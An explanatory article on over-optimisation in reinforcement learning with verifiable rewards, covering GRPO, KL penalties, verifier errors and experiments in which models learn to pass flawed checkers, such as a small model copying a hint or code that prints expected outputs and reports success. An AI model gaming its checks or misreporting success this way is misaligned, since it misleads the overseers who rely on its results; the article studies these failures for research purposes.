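# Over-optimisation and robustness in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

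## What are verifiable rewards, and what does over-optimisation mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model attempts each task several times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Most current "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, have been trained with it.

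The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Tulu 3* kept the same training loop but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave ten points if the answer passed and none if it failed. Half of its roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a word limit. Two months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on checkable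 tasks alone, straight after pretraining. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One training step

Each training step starts with prompts, such as competition problems. The policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over answers, samples a group of answers to each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step, and ran for 10,400 steps. A verifier then gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, the verifier is a program that reads the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known solution. For code, it runs the submission against a set of tests.

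The last part is the update. Older practice trained an extra network to predict how well each answer would do, and reinforced answers that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

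where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Take eight answers of which two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the two passing answers and lowers it for every token in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) warns that this convention affects the estimate.)

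| Passes out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The top and bottom rows matter later. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group produces no update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with k passes among G answers, the update equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G, times the difference between the average direction that favours the passes and the average direction that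 favours the failures. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the answers pass or all fail.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G samples is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.95. As a model gets better at its training tasks, it therefore learns from fewer of its samples. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44%.

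The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct. If one of the two passing answers has a bug that the tests missed, it still receives the same +1.73 as the correct one. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is called an accepted error.

The full training objective has a second term, the KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

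KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y sampled from π, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy favours answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. If the reference model used one solution method a quarter of the time and another the rest of the time, and the trained policy always uses the first, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. Training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence. Developers choose very different values of β. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu model used 0.05 with a reward of ten points. DeepSeek used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit total drift.

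### Over-optimisation is a problem of measurement

The worry that training on a score will make it less reliable is older than language models. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

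*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this kind of training, describes the form of over-optimisation that applies here. The model gets better at the objective it trains on, but that objective diverges from the true goal, so performance on the goal first improves and then deteriorates. In overfitting, the model memorises its training examples, so its score rises on those examples and falls on held-out tasks, even though both scores measure the same thing. *Lecture 9*, a set of slides that accompanies the book, calls over-optimisation a problem of the metric and not of generalisation.

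Held-out tasks expose overfitting, but they don't expose over-optimisation if the same kind of checker marks them. Suppose someone trains a model on a thousand programming exercises with ten tests each. If the model has overfitted, it passes the training exercises but fails new ones. If it has over-optimised, it passes the new exercises too, because it has learned to write code that handles the sort of input found in short test suites. Its score drops only when someone marks the same programs with a hundred tests each.

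The word also has a looser sense. Lambert's own chapter on regularisation applies "over-optimization" to any case where a model learns too much from one reward and gets worse outside its training distribution. This wider sense is more useful for RLVR, where it means that continued training raises the training reward while something the designers wanted gets worse. But it doesn't specify the cause, and at least four things can make a model decline late in training. The verifier may accept wrong answers, the model may overfit, its outputs may narrow to a few habitual solutions, or the training calculations may go wrong. As an example of the last, Lambert describes probability ratios so unstable, in long answers and large models, that a single token dominates an update. Only the first of the four is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and each needs a different fix.

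### Hackable rewards, and a curve that rises and falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average score of a policy under one reward function and J₂(π) its average score under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

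J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one measure and lowers the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the owner values these at 1 and 2. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms earns more reward than another set that the owner values more.

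The second, harmless case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues show that once the set includes every policy that acts partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A single wrong answer that the verifier accepts is enough to make its reward hackable. For example, a prompt might have one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts and one answer that it rejects. A policy that splits evenly between the correct and the rejected answer has an average reward of 0.5 and is right half the time. Switching to a policy that always gives the accepted wrong answer raises the reward to 1 and lowers accuracy to zero.

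Nearly every real checker is hackable by this standard, so the label is weaker than it sounds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for an unhackable reward clearly too restrictive, and asks for a definition that first says what counts as a reasonable proxy and then sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The current definition also concerns which policies exist, not which ones training reaches. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which training moves from a better policy to a worse one with a higher reward.

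For learned reward models there is good evidence that it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a "true" score that they could compute cheaply thousands of times, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, their reinforcement learning runs fitted the curve

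R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). A proxy with a smaller β therefore allows much more training before the turn, and larger proxies did turn over later and more gently. More preference data helped too, though perhaps not by much per label. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the KL divergence worth spending grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

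If a proxy were simply the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would always rise with the proxy score, though by less. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors in their proxies must have had some structure that training could exploit. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. These measurements do not support that claim, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

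### Why developers expected a program to be safer

A learned reward model is a neural network that gives some bad outputs high scores, and a strong optimiser finds those outputs. A program that compares two numbers has few such faults or none. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported avoiding neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they could be hacked during large-scale training. It did use one for general helpfulness, but limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states the hope for verifiable rewards most strongly: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker."

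The checks behind verifiable rewards can be exact and still cover only part of what the designers wanted. A compiler reliably shows whether code compiles, but not whether it does what it should. An answer matcher checks only the last line of a solution, so a lucky guess after a bad derivation earns full marks. A test suite runs a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to include, and Moya and colleagues note that code can pass on all of those and fail on others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, add that when nobody has measured the gap between a checker and the true objective, a rising reward does not distinguish progress from a hack.

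The training tasks also cover only part of what a model should be able to do. A reward for arithmetic doesn't measure whether the model still answers history questions properly. *Tulu 3*, which named the method, reports this effect under "Overoptimization Happens". When grade-school mathematics was the only training task and answers were checked by exact matching, runs that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations, although in one comparison the run that moved furthest had the best average. Matching a number leaves little room for wrong answers to be accepted, so the more likely explanation is that the reward did nothing to protect the model's other abilities. The final 8-billion-parameter model shows a small trade-off. Its score on the grade-school problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and its overall average from 64.4 to 64.8,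 while its safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5 and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 56.1 to 55.0, though differences of a point or so may be noise.

### What can get worse, and how to see it

"Robustness" means how well performance holds up when something differs from training, and the word is of little use until one says what differs. Researchers on RLVR vary at least five things:

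- The wording of the prompt. A robust model still solves a word problem after someone changes the names in it, or inserts a false hint that the answer is 12.
- The task. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned a card game where jack, queen and king all count as ten, and then had to play with the values 11, 12 and 13. In the same study's street-navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples cut it to 1.3%.
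- The scoring, as when a hundred tests replace ten and the model's programs have to pass them all.
- The variety of solutions. A model that can attack a geometry problem with coordinates or with a classical construction has something left when one approach fails.
- Honesty about failure. Faced with a bug it cannot fix, a model may report that the tests still fail, or it may write code that prints the expected outputs and announce success.

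A model can gain on one of these and lose on another during the same run.

Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at particular training steps and test each one to see when a change sets in. The Tülu team examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept one from before the end of the run at all three model sizes.

Entropy, H = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible answers y to a prompt x. Four equally likely answers give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.17. There are too many possible long answers to list, so in practice teams average the entropy of the next-token choice along sampled text. Training is meant to lower entropy somewhat, because it should concentrate probability on correct answers. But if a policy always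 produces the same attempt, every attempt in a group gets the same reward, and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators usually estimate it by drawing more than k samples and computing one minus the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. In the worked example, two of the eight answers are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. In most experiments, "correct" means that a verifier accepted the answer, so wrong answers that it accepts inflate pass@k just as they inflate the reward.

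Comparing pass@k at small and large k reveals a kind of decline that average accuracy does not show. A model that solves each of two test problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@8 of 0.94. If, after more training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@8 drops to 0.50.

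## When can the reward rise while correctness falls?

Moya and colleagues work out when training makes a model worse while its reward rises, by following two numbers. The acceptance rate p is the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts, which for a reward of 1 or 0 is the same as the average reward. The accepted-error share q is the fraction of those accepted answers that are wrong. As long as the verifier never rejects a correct answer, true correctness is

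p(1 − q).

Suppose a run raises p, the share of sampled answers the verifier accepts, from 0.5 to 0.8, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, from 0.2 to 0.6. At the start, the verifier accepts 50 of every 100 answers, and 10 of those are wrong. By the end, it accepts 80, and 48 of those are wrong. The number of correct answers falls from 40 to 32, while the reward rises by 30 percentage points.

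A rising q lowers correctness only if it grows fast enough compared with p. If q had stopped at 0.5, the model would still give 40 correct answers in 100, and with any smaller q it would give more.

### Gains from acceptance, losses from the mix

Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change as training proceeds. By the product rule, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′.

The quantity (1 − q)p′ is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, and pq′ is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong. The reward and correctness therefore part ways when

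pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

In the example, p averages 0.65 over the run and q averages 0.4. The gain is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the loss is 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, so the net drop is 0.08.

Moya and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient in an idealised form of training called gradient flow, where the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The average reward never falls in this setting and rises whenever the weights move, so any fall in correctness coincides with a rise in reward. The condition has to hold only for a moment to produce two policies that fit Skalse and colleagues' definition, and correctness may recover afterwards.

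By the same arithmetic, a decline in correctness is likely to come late in training. A model with an acceptance rate of 0.5 can still improve a lot by getting more answers accepted, but at 0.98 it has almost no room to improve this way, so even a slow drift towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts lowers its correctness.

### Hack bias and leakage

To find out what moves q, Moya and colleagues track the odds of an accepted error against a correct answer. Let c, h and n be the directions in which the weights must move to raise, respectively, the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. (Each is a gradient, a list with one number per weight.) Under gradient flow, the logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

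p(1 − p) × [(h − c)·(c − n) + q‖h − c‖²].

The error share grows if and only if the bracketed term is positive. The factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast the share changes. The change is slow when the verifier accepts almost everything or almost nothing.

The term q‖h − c‖² is the hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward like any other accepted answer, so they contribute to each update in proportion to their share q. Moving the weights towards them makes them more common, which increases their contribution to the next update. The term is never negative, and it is zero only if there are no accepted errors or if h and c are equal, which happens when changes to the weights cannot separate accepted errors from correct answers.

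Moya and colleagues call the term (h − c)·(c − n) correctness-to-hack leakage. It measures whether the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also turns correct answers into accepted errors. In a coding task, for example, rejected programs might be long and muddled, correct programs shorter, and fake programs that merely print the expected outputs shorter still. Leakage is then positive, because a model that learns to write shorter programs moves first from rejected programs to correct ones and then from correct programs to fakes. If the rejected programs were instead the shortest, because the model tended to give up early, learning to write longer programs would move it away from the fakes. Leakage would then be negative and would work against the hack bias.

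The researchers tested this on a contextual bandit, a toy model in which the policy picks one answer from a fixed list for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected answers, and the policy had four trainable numbers shared across all prompts. Every run began with two thirds of answers accepted. The starting leakage was −1 and the starting hack bias was 4q, so the error share should grow from the start only if q begins above 0.25.

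Substituting the gradient into the divergence condition gives a second test, for whether correctness falls:

q × [leakage + hack bias] > (1 − p) × ‖(c − n) + q(h − c)‖².

The table applies both tests to the three starting points, using the average features that the researchers gave each group of answers.

| Starting q | Starting correctness | Leakage + hack bias | Left side | Right side | What happened to correctness |
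|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.6 | −0.06 | 0.36 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | +0.2 | 0.06 | 0.34 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +1.0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Fell throughout |

The middle run is the most worrying because correctness rose at first. The error share was growing from the start, but acceptance grew fast enough to outweigh it. As p approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. If the directions c, h and n kept their starting differences, the error share at which correctness starts to fall would be about 0.46 when p is two thirds, 0.33 when p is 0.9, and 0.25 in the limit. Moya and colleagues found that leakage stayed close to −1 during this run. Replacing the four-number policy with a small neural network gave the same three outcomes.

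In another comparison, they kept the starting acceptance and the starting q of 0.3, and changed only the features of the rejected answers. With a leakage of +1, correctness began to fall after a brief rise. With −1 it fell later, and with −3 it did not fall over the range they plotted. Whether correctness falls therefore depends on the features of the rejected answers as well as the verifier's error rate, so even an exact measurement of the error rate is not enough to predict it.

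### The ideal optimum leaves the mix alone

There is an older theoretical result that points the other way. Suppose that training, instead of following a gradient for a while, found the exact policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. That policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and then everything is rescaled. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model.

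In one example, the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.2, gives an accepted error with probability 0.1 and gives a rejected answer with probability 0.7. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for accepted answers is exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Applying it gives weights of 1.478, 0.739 and 0.7, which rescale to probabilities of 0.507, 0.253 and 0.240.

| β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | q |
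|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.240 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.0001 | 1/3 |

Accepted correct answers and accepted errors both become more common, and their ratio stays at two to one. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter, because it removes rejected answers and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged. In the divergence condition, q′ is zero on every prompt, so the loss is zero. Correctness can therefore only rise, but not above 1 − q, which is two thirds here. The accepted errors become more than three times as common, so a user would see more of them even though the model had improved.

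This result depends on the KL penalty. If the reward is 1 or 0, every policy that gives only accepted answers achieves the maximum, including one that gives only accepted errors. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the reward alone does not distinguish among these infinitely many policies. Adding the penalty, with any positive β, leaves a single best policy, the reweighted reference model. It still gives some rejected answers but comes closer to the pure two-to-one mix as β shrinks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) derives the same policy as the one nearest to the reference model in KL divergence among all policies that reach a given average reward. In the example, a policy whose answers are all accepted must have a KL divergence of at least −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 from the reference, and only the two-to-one mix attains this minimum.

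Checks on real training data can mislead if they pool q over many prompts, because pooled q can change even though the mix stays constant for each prompt. Suppose the reference model gets 80% of its answers to an easy prompt accepted, a tenth of them wrongly, and 10% of its answers to a hard prompt accepted, half of them wrongly. Pooled over both prompts, q is 0.13/0.90, or about 0.14. After perfect filtering, all answers to both prompts pass, and pooled q is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.30. Pooled q roughly doubles although neither prompt's mix has changed, and correctness rises from 0.385 to 0.70. A rising pooled q may therefore mean only that the model has started to get hard problems accepted. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues calculate the share for each prompt and then average across prompts.

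### Why gradient training departs from the filter

Ordinary training may not reach the policy that the filter result describes. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, often with β at or near zero. More importantly, gradient steps do not multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, even on a single prompt.

In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer. Raising the average reward by gradient ascent increases the logit of each accepted answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the logit of a common accepted answer rises faster than that of a rare one. For two accepted answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Li and colleagues give (π₁ − π₂)(1 − p) as the rate at which the logarithm of π₁/π₂ changes, where p is the total probability of all accepted answers. In the prompt above, the accepted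 error has probability 0.1 and the correct answer has probability 0.2, so the logarithm of their ratio starts to change at the rate 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.07, and the error becomes less likely relative to the correct answer. If the two probabilities were swapped, the error would become relatively more likely, at the same initial rate.

This drift acts on individual answers, which can reverse the result. Suppose the correct probability of 0.2 is spread evenly over twenty solutions, each with a probability of 0.01, while the accepted error is a single answer with a probability of 0.1. Correct answers are still twice as common overall, but the error is ten times as likely as any one of them, so the rate becomes 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.01) = +0.063. A single accepted error can therefore overtake a large set of correct solutions. Real models don't have a separate logit for every answer, so these figures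 illustrate the tendency but don't predict its size.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO on a model of this kind and find that the probability assigned to correct solutions eventually concentrates on the one that started with the most. They present this as a loss of diversity. But a wrong answer that always passes the verifier receives the same reward as a correct one, so by the same mathematics the probability can concentrate on the wrong answer.

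A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and answer, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. Li and colleagues write the change in any answer's log-probability as an average over all training prompts, where each prompt contributes according to how closely the gradients of its rewarded answers align with that answer's gradient. Rewards on one problem can therefore make an accepted error on another more or less likely, depending partly on how many prompts have the same accepted wrong answer. Sharing weights also changes the leakage in Moya and colleagues' formula. If a model has one answer of each kind and a separate logit for each, leakage is always −1 and the error share grows only when q is above one half. In the bandit, where all answers shared four numbers, initial leakage ranged from −3 to +1, depending on the features of the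 rejected answers.

A KL penalty pulls a policy back towards the filter, but this can lower true accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a two-layer model on single-digit multiplication with a verifier that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. In the version where no two problems shared a wrong answer, training without a penalty suppressed the accepted errors and reached a true accuracy of 0.978. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.3, the original mix of correct answers and accepted errors returned, and true accuracy was 0.821.

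### A language model that learned to copy the hint

Moya and colleagues then looked for the divergence in a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2-0.5B. They designed the task to be easy to hack. Each prompt contains six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are correct but whose first ten contain at least one mistake, so a model can pass by copying the hint even though its full answer is wrong.

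Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of demonstrations. Some solved the task, some copied the hint and some had a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. The results are averages over five runs, measured on test prompts not used in training.

| Demonstrations (solved / copied / rejected) | Stage | Accepted | Correct | q |
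|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If training had acted purely as a filter, and every prompt had started with the same mix of answers, correctness in the first setting would have risen to about 44%. Instead, it fell to 2.2% after only 320 sampled answers. The test prompts were new combinations of digits and tables, so ordinary held-out testing with the same verifier would have shown near-perfect generalisation.

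This is strong evidence that the divergence also occurs outside gradient flow, with sampled answers, finite steps and a standard optimiser, but weak evidence about how often it happens. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints beforehand, and copied hints were more common than correct solutions when GRPO began. Copying a hint is also much easier than making six replacements. A model that has never produced an accepted error gets no reward for one, and the bandit that began with a q of 0.1 improved throughout.

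The theory assumes that the verifier and the set of prompts stay fixed, but a team that adds tests halfway through a run changes p and q without changing the model. The theory also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some, true correctness also includes the probability that the model gives a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Training lowers that probability, so correctness could fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

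### Random mistakes behave differently

A verifier can make many mistakes and still train a model well, provided the mistakes are random. Rad and colleagues study a verifier that tosses a weighted coin each time. It accepts a correct answer with one fixed probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer with another, the false positive rate (FPR). The difference between them is Youden's index:

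J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. On average, a correct answer earns TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so a correct answer is worth J more than a wrong one. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, leaves that gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. If the model has one correct and one wrong answer to choose from, and w is the probability of the wrong one, then w changes at the rate

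w′ = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero the wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise makes training slower (roughly twice as slow at J = 0.5) but does not change where it ends up.

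They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, with 10,239 Python problems and no KL penalty. They flipped verdicts at random and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
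| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction clearly changes at zero. In the run where the verifier accepted 70% of wrong answers, the model still improved, even though about 83% of rewarded answers must have been wrong at the start, judging by the initial solve rate. A model can therefore still improve at a high q when the errors are random.

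The claim that noise does not affect the end point has less support. All the noisy runs finished below the clean one, and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether they would have caught up. The two runs with J = 0.3 also finished 1.4 points apart. Rad and colleagues relate this gap to late convergence rates, but by their formulas those rates would favour the run that accepted wrong answers, which did worse. The σ in their equation is a better explanation. At the initial solve rate, σ is about 0.44 when the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers and 0.19 when it rejects 70% of correct ones, so the idealised update is more than twice as strong in the second case.

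Training tolerates only limited verifier noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the reward signal while the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model as strongly as before.

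Real verifiers' errors are seldom random. A test suite that misses a bug once will miss it every time. Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of a model's wrong answers. If the errors are random, every wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.2 and every correct answer receives more, so the model can't raise its expected reward by moving probability to wrong answers. If the errors are persistent, a fifth of the wrong answers always receive 1 and the rest receive nothing. The model can then move probability to that fifth, which raises the false positive rate even though the verifier hasn't changed.

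In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, whose rates stay constant during training, from systematic errors, whose rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. In one experiment, the model did decimal arithmetic and the verifier accepted near misses as well as correct answers. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

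With persistent errors, correctness can therefore fall even while J is positive. In the example where p went from 0.5 to 0.8, the verifier accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 1. The false positive rate rose from 10 out of 60 wrong answers at the start to 48 out of 68 at the end, so J fell from 0.83 to 0.29 but stayed positive while correctness dropped. In the hint-copying model, J also stayed positive, falling from about 0.44 to just above zero. A developer who measured J only before training would have expected both models to improve.

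### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training log cannot guarantee that a developer will detect when the reward is rising while correctness falls. The log they consider contains all prompts, sampled answers and verdicts, along with the weights, probabilities and gradients at every step. It lacks only information about correctness from outside the verifier.

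Suppose two hypothetical training runs have the same initial weights, prompts, verifier and random seed, and differ only in whether some of the accepted answers are wrong. Both runs sample the same first answers, and the verifier returns the same verdicts because these depend only on the answers. The weights therefore change in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Since the two records are identical, an alarm that uses only the record goes off in both runs or in neither. Over repeated runs, its chance of catching real accepted errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

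Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help to find them. If we take any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or wrong and swap all the labels, the result fits the record equally well. A program that judges a particular accepted answer from this record behaves the same way under both labellings, but the right verdict differs, so under at least one of them it errs with probability at least one half.

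The same swap shows that no correction to training is guaranteed to work. If a correction makes accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely, then under the swapped labels it makes correct answers less likely without making accepted errors less likely. Moya and colleagues showed this in the bandit with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. At its strongest setting, the penalty at first made accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common under one labelling, and did the reverse under the other.

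A KL penalty is subject to the same limit, because it depends only on the policy and the reference model. It does restrict how far the policy can move. Under gradient flow starting from the reference model with acceptance p₀, the KL divergence stays below (1 − p₀)/β, so the probability of an accepted error can change by at most the square root of half that bound. With p₀ = 0.5, this is uninformative unless β exceeds 0.25, and limiting the change to ten percentage points requires a β of 25. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. Even a tight bound limits only how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the policy has already shifted from accepted errors to correct answers, the penalty pulls it back towards the errors.

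It is easy to read too much into these worst-case results, because they cover every labelling consistent with the verifier. Some of those labellings are absurd, such as one in which a program that prints the expected outputs is the correct solution and a working algorithm is the hack. Anybody who reads the two programs can rule that out. A monitor that looks for hard-coded outputs can work well because it adds knowledge of the task that the verifier's verdicts do not contain. Checking a sample of accepted answers, by hand or with a stricter test suite, can work for the same reason, but plotting the reward more often or storing more gradients adds no such knowledge. Moya and colleagues use labels from this kind of check in a method they call projected audit correction.

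## Do flawed checkers make models worse as training goes on?

Moya and colleagues designed their hint-copying task to be easy to hack. Researchers give two accounts of what training does when a checker's faults are harder to exploit. In the first, training amplifies the errors the checker accepts, as the model finds wrong answers that pass and gives them more and more often. In the second, the model already made these errors before training, the checker already missed them, and reinforcement learning only preserves them in about the same proportion, as the filter result predicts.

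The accepted-error share q should rise during training under the first account and stay level under the second. By the divergence condition, a rising q doesn't by itself mean that the model is getting worse. Many experiments also compare a model trained with a flawed checker to one trained with a better checker. The model trained with the flawed checker can do worse than the other and still be better than it was before training.

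### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

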